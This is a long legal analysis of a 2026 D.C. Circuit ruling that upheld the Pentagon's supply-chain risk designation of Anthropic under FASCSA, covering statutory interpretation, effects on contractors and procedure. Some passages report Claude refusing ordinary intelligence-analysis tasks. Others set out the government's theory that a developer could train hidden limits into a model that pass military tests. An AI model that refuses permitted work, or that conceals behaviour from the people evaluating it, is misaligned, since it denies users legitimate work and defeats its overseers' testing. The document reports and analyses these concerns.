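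Katsas himself favored a narrow reading of a phrase beginning with "otherwise" in *United States v. Fischer*, the case of a man who entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. A criminal statute punishes anyone who corruptly destroys or conceals documents to keep them from an official proceeding, or who "otherwise obstructs" the proceeding. The D.C. Circuit read those last words broadly in 2023. Katsas dissented, arguing that they covered only interference with evidence, as the items before them did. The Supreme Court adopted a similar narrow reading in 2024 by a 6–3 vote. The parallel is imperfect because *Fischer* involved a possible 20-year prison sentence and a list with a more obvious common subject. But the case shows that a list can limit the general phrase that follows it even when that phrase begins with "otherwise".

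Henderson's reading has difficulties too. "Extract data" doesn't in itself imply wrongdoing, although in this list it presumably means theft. "Maliciously" modifies only one verb, and Congress could easily have put it in front of them all. And if both this law and Section 3252 require hostility, it is hard to say why Congress replaced Section 3252's "adversary" with "any person" and its "subvert" with "manipulate". Congress may have wanted to cover criminals, disloyal employees and others who are not foreign adversaries, but that explains "any person" better than it explains "manipulate".

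The most vulnerable part of Henderson's reading is its emphasis on deception. A supplier might openly threaten to stop supporting a weapons system during a battle unless the Pentagon met its demands. The threat would deceive no one, but a military would still badly want protection against it. Under her reading, the Pentagon might have to rely on other tools, such as contract remedies or the Defense Production Act.

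On the wording alone, Henderson's argument is somewhat stronger than the majority's, because she gives each word in the list its own meaning. The majority's best point is its comparison with Section 3252, which is good evidence that FASCSA is broader than that section but weak evidence that it is broad enough to cover a supplier's openly stated limits.

### The evidence of a risk

In August, Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, called the Pentagon's record "slim". A month later, Katsas found "ample support". The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because the judges were looking for evidence of different things. Lin was looking for reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and she found very little. Katsas needed evidence only that Anthropic builds limits into Claude, which the company had admitted, and that those limits might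 get in the military's way.

For the second, the majority relied partly on Claude's past refusals. PJ Media reports that Claude had declined requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. These are ordinary tasks for an intelligence analyst, but a general-purpose model trained to be cautious about violence may decline them because it fails to distinguish a person planning an attack from an analyst reading about one.

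But the refusals do not show that Anthropic would use training to win an argument over a contract. None of the refused tasks was mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing, so Claude was not enforcing the two restrictions that caused the dispute. Anthropic also responded to the refusals by building Claude Gov. The refusals do show that training can make Claude unhelpful to the military in ways that neither side wanted.

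The overseas operation matters more to the majority's reasoning. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation" left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. RedState notes that Anthropic itself put press reports into the record identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January.

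Anthropic denies that it raised any concern. According to press accounts, its employee put the question to Palantir after the capture, which is hard to reconcile with the operation still being under way. Amodei also assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object, but the Pentagon can fairly reply that reassurance after the fact does not settle what will happen next time. It had learned that one of its contractors could not tell whether Anthropic approved of a mission, which is a practical worry for a commander regardless of whose account of the conversation is right.

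The majority also held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract allowed. Katsas had raised this concern in May. AI companies replace their models every few months, and each replacement has gone through new training, so one model's passing the military's tests is little evidence of how its successor will behave.

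The majority upheld the designation without doubting Anthropic's good intentions, so Katsas did not need to accept the Pentagon's harshest claim, that the company had a bad motive. The department's stated reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Henderson described the memorandum as accusing Anthropic of "mal-intent" and a bad motive.

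### The claim the government dropped

The Pentagon changed its account of the danger during the litigation. At first it relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic held an "operational veto" over Claude, meaning the company could interfere with the model after the military had installed it. That would be alarming if true, because Anthropic could disable Claude during a mission.

At a hearing in California in March, Anthropic's lawyer said the company cannot alter Claude or cut off access to it once it is running on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this, S&P Global reports. The government conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without the department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. Its lawyer argued instead that trust had broken down and that Anthropic might tamper with future updates. Lin wondered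 why questioning how things work would lead anyone to suspect a company of building in a "kill switch".

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing in April, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. By May, according to Anthropic's last brief before the argument, the government had abandoned the veto claim. The brief, as quoted by Law&Crime, said the Pentagon's "true concern" was now that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it, and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification" and argued that the retreat alone made Hegseth's action unlawful.

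The newer theory is more plausible technically. Developers control what goes into a model before delivery, and no set of tests can cover every request a user might make, so a hidden tendency that appears only in rare circumstances could easily go unnoticed.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, there is little evidence that Anthropic intended to restrict its models secretly. It had argued for its restrictions openly and lost a $200 million agreement over them, which a supplier planning to impose them in secret would be unlikely to do. Second, the same worry applies to every AI developer. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, and their models are opaque too. Anthropic differed in refusing the "all lawful uses" term. A company that had accepted the term would breach its contract by training its model to refuse lawful military work, whereas Anthropic could say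 that it was enforcing an agreed limit. This difference affects what a supplier is entitled to do, but it is little evidence of what the supplier is likely to hide.

Secret limits would come much closer than open ones to meeting Henderson's definition, because they would involve deception. If the Pentagon had shown a serious risk of secret limits, she might have had to uphold the designation under that definition. The majority's broader definition did not require the Pentagon to prove secrecy.

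### Less intrusive measures

FASCSA required Hegseth to find, in addition to a risk, that exclusion was necessary and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. He did so in his March 3 determination.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contract in the ordinary way, and that the designation did much more damage to its reputation because it "branded" the company as a threat to national security. According to the National Law Review, the majority doubted that the damage was serious, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The majority added that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have carried the same stigma.

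The point about the valuation is weak because investors may value a company highly for its growing civilian business, even while it loses government work and the customers who depend on that work. The same judges had accepted in April that Anthropic was losing contracts and customers because of the designation. The point about stigma is better, but it holds only if the Pentagon would have announced its fears when cancelling the contracts. Agencies can end contracts for their own convenience without calling the supplier a danger.

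A stronger argument for the Pentagon is that cancelling one contract would not have removed Claude, which the military mostly obtained through other companies. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon did not govern every product those companies sold. The Pentagon needed a way to reach its contractors and subcontractors if it wanted to remove Claude from all its work, and FASCSA provides one.

The Pentagon could also have excluded Claude only where a refusal would be dangerous. A model that helps direct an air defense system raises different concerns from one that drafts training manuals. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system, which would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. The word "reasonably" gives the Pentagon some discretion, since a measure may exist but take too long in a war. But nearly any large department could say that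 reviewing its systems would be slow and costly. If that is always enough, the requirement will rarely stop an exclusion. The Pentagon also allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it could tolerate the risk in at least some systems for a while and could have used part of that time to identify them.

### Deference on national security

The majority reviewed these findings lightly. In words quoted by CCIA, it said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security". The government's lawyers had argued for this, writing in a passage reproduced by Law&Crime that deference is "at its apex" when the defense secretary makes a prediction about national security. Katsas concluded that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority in doing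 it.

Judges have good reasons to be modest about such predictions. They cannot test Claude themselves on classified networks, and they would not bear the consequences if the model failed during an attack. Predicting whether a future version might refuse an order requires guessing about technology and a company's behavior, which the Pentagon is better placed to do. The danger is that a court defers to a judgment the Pentagon never really made, or made on facts that turned out to be wrong, as with the operational veto.

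This deference does not extend to the meaning of "manipulate". Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws, federal judges generally have to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges can therefore accept Henderson's objection without second-guessing any military judgment. A court could believe everything the Pentagon said about the risk of relying on Claude and still hold that Congress did not authorize this response to an open disagreement over contract terms.

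## Does the ruling threaten all defense contractors?

Vincent quotes the former officials as writing that the panel's ruling, if it stands, "will threaten all defense contractors". Anthropic makes almost the same claim in its rehearing petition. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argues that the panel turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

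Taken literally, the officials' sentence means the Pentagon can now lawfully designate any company that works for it. To prove that, they would have to show that every contractor's ordinary business can meet FASCSA's conditions. A narrower claim is that the Pentagon can designate any contractor that limits how customers use its product. To support that claim, the officials would have to show that the majority's reasoning extends beyond Claude and that the law's other conditions would not stop the Pentagon. The sentence could also be a prediction that contractors will concede sooner in negotiations and criticize the Pentagon less, whether or not a designation would survive in court. Only evidence of how companies behave could establish that prediction.

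The officials' more specific warnings are closer to the modest claim and the prediction. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes them as saying that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" exposes it to a designation. They also wrote that the ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor".

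Their sentence is too narrow in one respect. Any federal agency can use the section of FASCSA that Hegseth used, as TechNet, a technology industry association, and three similar groups pointed out in their April brief to the D.C. Circuit, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). So a company that sells software to the Department of Agriculture has as much reason to study the ruling as one that sells it to the Navy.

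### The conditions a designation must still meet

The ruling left FASCSA's limits in place. The Pentagon can exclude a company only if the company supplies a covered article, the head of the agency finds that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The company can also ask a court to review the decision. Some of these limits restrain the Pentagon much more than others.

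The requirement of a covered article is the firmest, because it depends on what a company sells, not on the Pentagon's opinion of it. But the definition, as TechNet quotes it, is broad enough to cover products and services that include "embedded or incidental information technology". A fighter jet easily qualifies, and so does a truck with a computer in its engine. A repair service whose mechanics log their work on tablets might also qualify, since the tablets are incidental to the service. Boots, fuel, steel plate and ordinary bolts do not qualify. The military buys a lot of these goods, but the largest defense contractors earn most of their money from products that contain electronics.

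The national security finding is a weaker limit. The head of the agency must make it, so a contracting officer cannot impose a designation alone. According to the associations, the statute also requires the agency head to obtain a joint recommendation that the supply-chain risk is significant and to notify Congress. These steps involve several officials and give lawmakers a chance to object, but they do not limit which companies an agency head may choose, and after this ruling judges will review the choice with considerable deference. The finding must still be believable, and the Pentagon would struggle to explain why national security requires it to exclude, for example, the company that runs a base's gym-booking system.

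The majority's treatment of less intrusive measures is more worrying for contractors, because it accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" from Claude. But the majority reasoned that reviewing Claude's many uses would be too slow and costly, which applies less to most other suppliers. If a company sells the Pentagon one program for one purpose, the Pentagon doesn't need a system-by-system review. A judge could then follow everything Katsas wrote and still ask why the Pentagon didn't change the contract or buy a different program.

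FASCSA normally requires an agency to give a company notice and a chance to respond before acting, though the agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security interest. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because hearing from the company first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. If later panels follow that reasoning, a contractor denied a chance to respond will have the hardest time challenging that denial when the agency head had already firmly made up his mind.

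Companies can challenge a designation in court, as Anthropic did, but review is slow and, as the court's opinion notes, only the D.C. Circuit can provide it. A panel of that court must normally follow an earlier panel's reading of a law. Every company that challenges a designation will therefore start from Katsas's definition of "manipulate", unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes that definition or Congress amends the statute. This is the strongest basis for the officials' claim that the ruling matters to contractors generally.

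Even on a fast schedule, Anthropic waited more than six months for a decision, and the designation stayed in force throughout. Anthropic could wait because it had a large and growing civilian business. A company with 60 employees and one customer might go out of business before it won its case.

### Five suppliers under the two readings

Katsas reads FASCSA to mean that a supplier manipulates a product when it controls the product's design or operation, whatever its motive. Henderson reads the law to cover only subversive acts that involve deception. Within days of the ruling, lawyers who advise contractors began testing the majority's reading on hypothetical cases.

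Suppose the Pentagon uses an online software service, and the supplier can cut off access if the bill goes unpaid. Procurement lawyers writing in the National Law Review in September concluded that the government could treat such a company as a supply-chain risk, because it could "deny" the government access. They seem to be right under the majority's definition. A supplier that suspends an account controls how the product operates and declines to allow its use, even if its motive is respectable. Henderson would not treat this company as a risk, because it stated the term openly in its contract.

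The Pentagon would have more trouble meeting the remaining conditions. It could remove the risk by paying the bill, or it could insist that the supplier keep working, as standard federal contract terms require during a dispute. A designation would look more reasonable if the software ran an air defense network and the supplier had threatened to switch it off during an attack.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, raises the same worry about cloud providers and about a logistics contractor that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without enough protection. The logistics contractor fits the definition less well, because a company that keeps its employees home is not arranging or controlling a piece of technology, unless it also runs, say, a cargo-tracking system that stops working when its staff leave.

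Companies that push software updates fit the majority's definition more easily, and there are far more of them. Updates are meant to change how a product works, and the lawyers in the National Law Review noted that the government could call this manipulation. Anthropic was able to restrict its model and had declared that it intended to, while an ordinary vendor has given no sign that it will send the Pentagon an unwelcome update. A later panel might treat that difference as decisive. But FASCSA refers to the risk that a person "may" act, which an agency could read to cover ability alone.

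Henderson's reading excludes routine updates, but a well-meaning company with poor security could still face designation even if the full court adopted the entire dissent. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, so the saboteur need not be the supplier. In 2020, for example, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to network software from SolarWinds, an American company. SolarWinds had unknowingly sent the code to thousands of customers, including federal agencies.

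The officials' warning is strongest for AI developers with usage policies, because they most resemble Anthropic. But a written policy alone is probably not enough for a designation. Katsas's concern, as quoted by MeriTalk, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". A developer that can only sue the Pentagon for breaking the contract has no control over what the model does in battle. Many ordinary license terms, such as bans on reselling or reverse-engineering software, wouldn't give a company that control either.

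But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading, that training is manipulation. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that in the California case the government conceded that Claude was "no riskier to the national security" than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. If so, the definition also covers Anthropic's competitors, and they have avoided designation because they have not had the same dispute with the Pentagon.

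Oddly, the ruling's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which took over Pentagon business that Anthropic had lost. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* describes how OpenAI dealt with the same two subjects, unmanned killing and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would limit the use of ChatGPT for both through its own usage constraints, not through protections written into the contract. If those constraints work inside the model, they are closer to what Katsas called manipulation than a contract clause would be. The Pentagon's satisfaction with the arrangement protects OpenAI, but that could end after one badly timed refusal.

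Henderson's reading would protect a developer that discloses its limits, but not one that accepted the "all lawful uses" term and then secretly trained its model to refuse some of those uses.

On either reading, the ruling does not threaten a company that machines metal brackets for aircraft wings. The brackets contain no information technology, so they are not covered articles, and the Pentagon would need another law to exclude their maker. Many small defense suppliers are in this position, so the officials' sentence is wrong if "all" is meant literally. But even adding a strain sensor to a bracket would give it embedded technology, and its maker could then face designation.

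Neither reading of the definition covers a company that only criticizes the Pentagon in public, such as in an op-ed or testimony to Congress, because it has not manipulated anything. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that even the majority accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized county officials, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for such speech.

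Most technology companies push updates or suspend unpaid accounts, so an official who wanted to punish one for its criticism could cite those practices and leave the criticism out of the written record. The company would then have to prove the real motive. A narrower definition would make such retaliation harder, because the official would also need some evidence of sabotage or something like it.

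Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also objects that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's doubts about the government's "AI-first" strategy, as though disagreement were itself a security risk. The majority's view has some merit, because what people say is often fair evidence of what they will do. If a supplier calls a kind of mission wrong, a commander has some reason to ask whether its product will work on that mission. But the government can then use each such statement to support a designation. In November a think tank allied with President Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case and, as Foretek reports, pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI models pose to the world. To avoid this risk, companies might publish fewer warnings.

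### The Pentagon's rights as a buyer

The officials' claim seems much less alarming if the Pentagon is viewed as a customer. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, wrote the only brief supporting the government before the panel ruled. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) makes a similar argument against the California judgment. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a "mission-critical" supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology, because that leaves commanders uncertain about what they have bought.

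The Supreme Court supported this principle in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), where it compared the government to a private business, free to choose whom it deals with and to set the terms on which it buys. An airline would not buy engines from a manufacturer that reserved the right to decide which routes they could fly. It also would not want a partner airline to use those engines on its flights, which is roughly why the Pentagon wants Claude out of its contractors' work as well as its own. On this view, the ruling threatens only companies that want to sell to the Pentagon on terms that defeat its purpose in buying.

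Katsas's opinion also depends on facts that few other suppliers share, including Claude's past refusals and the argument over an overseas operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also stressed that the war with Iran began within days of the break. The government can use these facts to argue that the case lacks broad importance.

A future company could cite all of these differences to argue that the Pentagon has too little evidence against it. But they would not help it dispute the meaning of "manipulate". A court's interpretation of a statute applies to everyone, and the definition Katsas adopted has no exception for suppliers with simple products or good relations with the Pentagon.

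The comparison with a private customer also has limits. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms usually buys elsewhere, and Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the judges in May that the Pentagon could have done the same. But Congress has limited the government's freedom as a buyer. Since 1994 it has directed agencies to buy commercial products where they can, largely on the terms that other customers accept. TechNet argues that this practice gets the government new technology quickly and cheaply, and that the designation endangers it by turning a dispute over commercial terms into a finding about national security. Nearly all commercial software comes with restrictions on use, so a supplier that sells to the Pentagon on its usual terms now has to consider what might happen if the Pentagon comes to dislike one of them.

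Henderson wrote in her dissent, as quoted by MeriTalk, that a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a national security threat. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, praised the ruling on X, writing that soldiers could rest easier now that companies would not "insert their opinions in the chain of command". He did not limit the point to Anthropic, and other suppliers have little reason to assume it excludes them.

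The officials are therefore right that the ruling threatens a large group of contractors, but wrong that it threatens all of them. A company is exposed if it sells technology, keeps some control over it after the sale or builds limits into it beforehand, and gets into a serious dispute with the Pentagon about that control. Many software companies and every leading AI developer could meet those conditions. A National Law Review analysis from October similarly concludes that the ruling could turn FASCSA from a tool against hostile or compromised suppliers into one that agencies can use against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

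### How the ban reaches other companies

Most contractors are far more likely to be affected by the designation because they use Claude than to be designated themselves. The ban applies to them through two standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing. According to TechNet, FAR 52.204-29 goes into nearly all invitations to bid and FAR 52.204-30 into nearly all contracts.

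A company that wants to bid must check whether its offer includes a prohibited product and, if it does, redesign the offer or ask for a waiver. A company that already has a contract must not provide Claude or use it "as part of the performance of the contract". Once the Pentagon applies the designation to a particular contract, the company must explain how it will reduce the risk, wait for any changes the Pentagon chooses to make to the contract, and remove Anthropic's products from the work. Even the bracket maker, which the Pentagon cannot designate, may have to stop using Claude to write its inspection reports.

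Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects case-by-case decisions about office systems that only indirectly support government work. The associations describe a harder problem with software. Programmers use Claude to write code that becomes part of larger programs, and a company often cannot tell which lines Claude wrote or remove them cleanly. Some companies also use Claude to test their products against the government's security standards and to find and fix weaknesses that hackers could exploit. It is unclear whether a contractor uses Claude in performing a contract if Claude wrote part of its software a year earlier.

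The Pentagon's deadlines made this more pressing. In the March memorandum that ordered Claude's removal, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told contracting officers to notify contractors within 30 days. Contractors had to confirm full compliance in writing within 180 days. The memorandum ruled out waivers, though Davies alone could grant a temporary exemption in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" if the office asking for it showed that there was no workable alternative. The associations said that in practice contracting officers were demanding answers within days or weeks. They also said that some companies would need at least six months to replace Claude and reach the same level of security, which is about as long as the memorandum allowed.

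They had reason to emphasize the costs, since many of their members use Claude and some have built products with Anthropic. Their brief gives no total cost and names no company that lost a contract. Microsoft (2026), which filed its own brief in the California case the day after Anthropic sued, also argued that immediate enforcement would impose significant costs and risks on government contractors. Many smaller firms, unlike Microsoft, cannot afford to go through their products one at a time.

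The 180 days ran out in early September, about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so these duties predate the ruling. The ruling removed the hope that a court would soon end them. Articles in the National Law Review advised contractors in September to expect more enforcement and in October to keep treating the ban as an active requirement.

Contractors across the defense industry have received variously worded requests to certify that they do not use Claude. Signing too broad a statement is risky because the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome, lists eliminating Anthropic's products entirely among the steps contractors should consider. If contractors did this,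 the designation would affect work well beyond defense without any order from the Pentagon.

Contractors face much less uncertainty than they did in April, when the associations did not know whether the ban on "any commercial activity" in Hegseth's February post was still coming. That month, in an order excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the D.C. Circuit judges described the designation as not affecting contractors' work for other customers. Roger Parloff reported in Lawfare that, at the summary judgment hearing in California, the government's own lawyer said Hegseth had no power beyond the procurement actions listed in the law. The California court then rejected the broader ban in its judgment.

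### Later orders and signs of caution

The government has used FASCSA again since the ruling, against a much more conventional target, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes orders from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, also wrote the associations' brief. Homeland Security's order for civilian agencies, published on October 20, cites known technical weaknesses in DeepSeek's products, the company's obligation to give the Chinese government certain access, and the intelligence value of the information its apps and models collect. The other two orders give no reasons.

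The civilian order would be valid under Henderson's reading as well as Katsas's, because she thought Congress was concerned with exactly this kind of risk, that a foreign government could extract data from a product. The order is therefore weak evidence of whether the Pentagon will use its wider power against American companies. The orders also came under a different part of FASCSA, which lets those three officials ban a source across many agencies but requires them to consult an interagency council and weigh a list of factors first. TechNet complained that Hegseth had imposed much the same ban on Anthropic throughout the Pentagon without taking those steps. Now that the panel has upheld the designation, an agency head who wants to exclude a supplier from an entire department has less reason to follow the longer procedure.

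The DeepSeek orders show how easily a ban on one company can affect others. DeepSeek gives its models away, so any company can build on them, and the civilian order covers products that developers made using its technology. Contractors have to make reasonable inquiries into whether their supply chains include such products.

The evidence that contractors have become more timid is mostly predictions. Four days after the ruling, Lyskawa (2026) reported in Law360 that the decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. TechNet had said in April that companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. Both predictions are plausible, because Anthropic's designation followed a public quarrel and a company that gives way quietly avoids an uncertain court case.

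Parts of the industry have still spoken out. Microsoft, which does a great deal of business with the military, sided with Anthropic under its own name. TechNet and its partners also supported Anthropic, and a week after the ruling, CCIA, one of those partners, criticized it as a potentially coercive tool in federal purchasing. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. These filings are consistent with some caution, since individual companies often leave criticism of a powerful customer to a trade association.

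Anthropic is a poor test of whether the ruling discourages contractors from speaking. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's extract from the April order, the judges did not think the company had shown that its own speech had been chilled. But Anthropic had already been penalized and had the money to keep fighting. The companies most likely to stay silent are smaller ones that depend on the Pentagon and have not yet spoken, and they leave no record of what they decided not to say.

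AI companies also face pressure not to give in, because they can lose other customers if they drop their safeguards to please one. The Chicago Council reports that after OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, employees sent a protest letter, a prominent executive left, and the uninstall rate for its app rose by nearly 300 percent.

Contract terms would be better evidence than public statements, because they would show whether AI companies now ask the Pentagon for fewer restrictions than they did in 2025. But a drop would be hard to attribute to the ruling, because in January, two months before he designated Anthropic, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Suppliers would probably have given up many of their restrictions even if the D.C. Circuit had ruled the other way.

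## Did the Pentagon decide first and find its reasons afterwards?

The former officials wrote, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, that the court "will validate a sham process" if the panel's decision stands. They mean both that Hegseth made up his mind before his department had done what FASCSA requires, and that the reasons the department then wrote down were not his real ones. The dates largely prove that he decided early, but they are much weaker evidence that the written reasons were a pretext.

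### The steps FASCSA requires

Section 4713, which Anthropic reprinted at the back of its opening brief, normally requires an agency to finish four steps before excluding a supplier.

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a "significant supply chain risk". They must review any risk assessment that a designated federal agency has made available.
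2. The agency notifies the supplier of the recommendation and, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, of the information behind it. The supplier then has 30 days to submit evidence and arguments.
3. The head of the agency considers the reply, consults the chief information security officer and makes a written determination. It must find that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and it must define the exclusion's scope.
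4. The agency notifies congressional leaders and committees. It sends them the recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment and a discussion of the alternatives it considered.

The officials' description of a legitimate review is close to this list. Anthropic's brief slightly overstates the first step by saying the recommendation must include a risk assessment. The officers must review an assessment if one is available, but the statute does not require anyone to write a new one.

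The notice to the supplier stays confidential until the agency head makes the determination. This protects a supplier that turns out to be harmless from a damaging public accusation. On February 27, Hegseth removed that protection by making the accusation on X before hearing from Anthropic. He did not break the confidentiality rule, because the Pentagon had not yet sent a notice.

In March, Hwang and Roland (2026) argued in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that these steps give judges a practical way to review an exclusion without second-guessing military policy. They wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and wanted a ruling that would preserve the Pentagon's lawful power over its suppliers. They thought the court had to decide only whether the Pentagon had made the required findings and followed the required procedures by the time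 it excluded Anthropic.

### The exception for urgent cases

The head of an agency can change the normal order of steps by determining that "an urgent national security interest requires the immediate exercise" of the power to exclude. The agency may then postpone notifying the supplier and Congress, and its head may make the written determination without waiting for the supplier's reply. The agency has 60 days to act on a determination made this way.

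The exception only delays these steps. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, the agency must send the supplier its notice, promptly consider the reply, and change the determination if the reply justifies it. It must also tell Congress about the exclusion within seven days of acting and later describe the urgent interest.

The exception does not mention the joint recommendation, the consultation with the security officer or the written findings, so an agency head apparently needs all three even in an emergency. The agency may also depart from the normal order only "to the extent necessary", which seems to rule out skipping any step that would have taken no time.

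Hegseth explained the urgency in one sentence of his determination, which repeats the statute's wording and adds no facts. Anthropic argued that this was a conclusion rather than a reason. It compared the statute's urgency exception to the "good cause" exception in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. That exception lets an agency skip public comment on a new rule, but the D.C. Circuit has read it narrowly and has usually required evidence that delay could do serious harm. Anthropic also cited *United States v. Ross* (2017) to argue that a government's own delay can disprove a claimed emergency. Anthropic said the Pentagon had known about the company's restrictions for more than a year and had accepted them until September 2025.

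The war with Iran is the best evidence that the matter was urgent. It began on February 28, and Hegseth signed the determination on its fourth day, when the military was already using Claude. A defense secretary could reasonably want to settle quickly whether a supplier might object to a mission. But Hegseth's sentence about urgency did not mention the war, and he had announced the designation a day before the fighting began. He presumably knew war was likely, which would explain the haste, but courts normally judge an agency's decision by the explanation the agency gave.

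A general concern for national security cannot be enough to invoke the urgency exception. Every exclusion under Section 4713 requires a finding about national security, so if that finding also proved urgency, no agency would ever have to hear from a supplier before excluding it.

### What happened, and when

The table compares the normal order with what the Pentagon did.

| Step | When the law normally requires it | When it happened in 2026 |
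|---|---|---|
| Joint recommendation | Before the notice and the determination | March 3, four days after Hegseth's post |
| Notice to the supplier, with reasons | At least 30 days before the determination, unless the supplier replies sooner | March 4 without reasons; the reasons came on March 19 |
| Supplier's reply | Before the determination | Afterwards, in a reconsideration that ended on June 3 |
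| Written determination | After considering the reply | March 3 |
| Notice to Congress | Before the exclusion takes effect | Not among the violations alleged in Anthropic's opening brief |

Whether the recommendation came too late depends on which act counts as the decision. Anthropic treats the February 27 post as the decision because Hegseth called it "final" and "effective immediately". On that view, the two officers recommended something he had already ordered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California likewise dated the government's actions to "February 27 and March 3". But the D.C. Circuit judges gave only March 3 in their April order, as reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy. The statute's wording favors the later date, because it restricts when an agency may exclude a supplier, not when its head may announce a plan to do so. If March 3 is correct, the recommendation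 could have met the legal requirement even if it arrived only minutes before the determination.

But a recommendation that late could hardly have informed the decision. Hegseth had publicly announced the result in a post on a Friday, and by Tuesday two officials who worked for him had agreed with it. Michael's memorandum, the Pentagon's main analysis of the risk, is undated, and he held neither of the jobs that FASCSA names. Hegseth's post also left the legal basis unclear. Lawfare, a national security law publication, initially wrote that it resembled a designation under Section 3252, partly because it did not mention notice or a chance to respond.

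The notice that reached Anthropic on March 4 gave no facts to support the designation and did not say that the Pentagon was relying on the urgency exception. Anthropic learned both on March 19, hours before the government had to answer its request to suspend the designation. The war does not explain this delay, because the recommendation and determination already existed when the Pentagon sent its notice, and attaching them would have taken almost no time. The Pentagon may withhold sensitive information, but it handed over these documents 16 days later.

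The Pentagon's reconsideration ended on June 3, three months after the determination, and left the exclusion in place. Anthropic informed the D.C. Circuit the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The company then filed a second petition, which the court combined with the first on June 24. The judges ordered another round of briefs, over Henderson's objection, and denied both petitions on September 25. FASCSA requires the head of an agency to review every determination once a year, so the Pentagon must review this one again by about March 2027.

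The June decision gave the government a better answer to the complaint about procedure, because it could now say that Anthropic had received the hearing the law requires, though later than usual. But Hegseth's department was reviewing its own decision while defending it in court, and reversing that decision would have meant abandoning the case.

### Why the majority called the errors harmless

Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that, before the May hearing, the government argued any procedural errors were harmless. The majority agreed, reasoning that giving Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

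Judges seldom return a case to an agency to fix a mistake that made no difference, and the challenger usually has to show that the mistake mattered. In its January 2026 judgment in *Dudt v. Driscoll*, a case about an Army course evaluation, the D.C. Circuit explained that "a do-over serves no purpose when an error causes no prejudice".

Some evidence supports the majority. The Pentagon eventually considered Anthropic's objections and kept the designation, even after its lawyers had dropped the "operational veto" claim. On Katsas's reading of FASCSA, the most important facts are that Anthropic trains limits into Claude and refused the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic disputes neither, so it is hard to see how a reply in March could have changed them.

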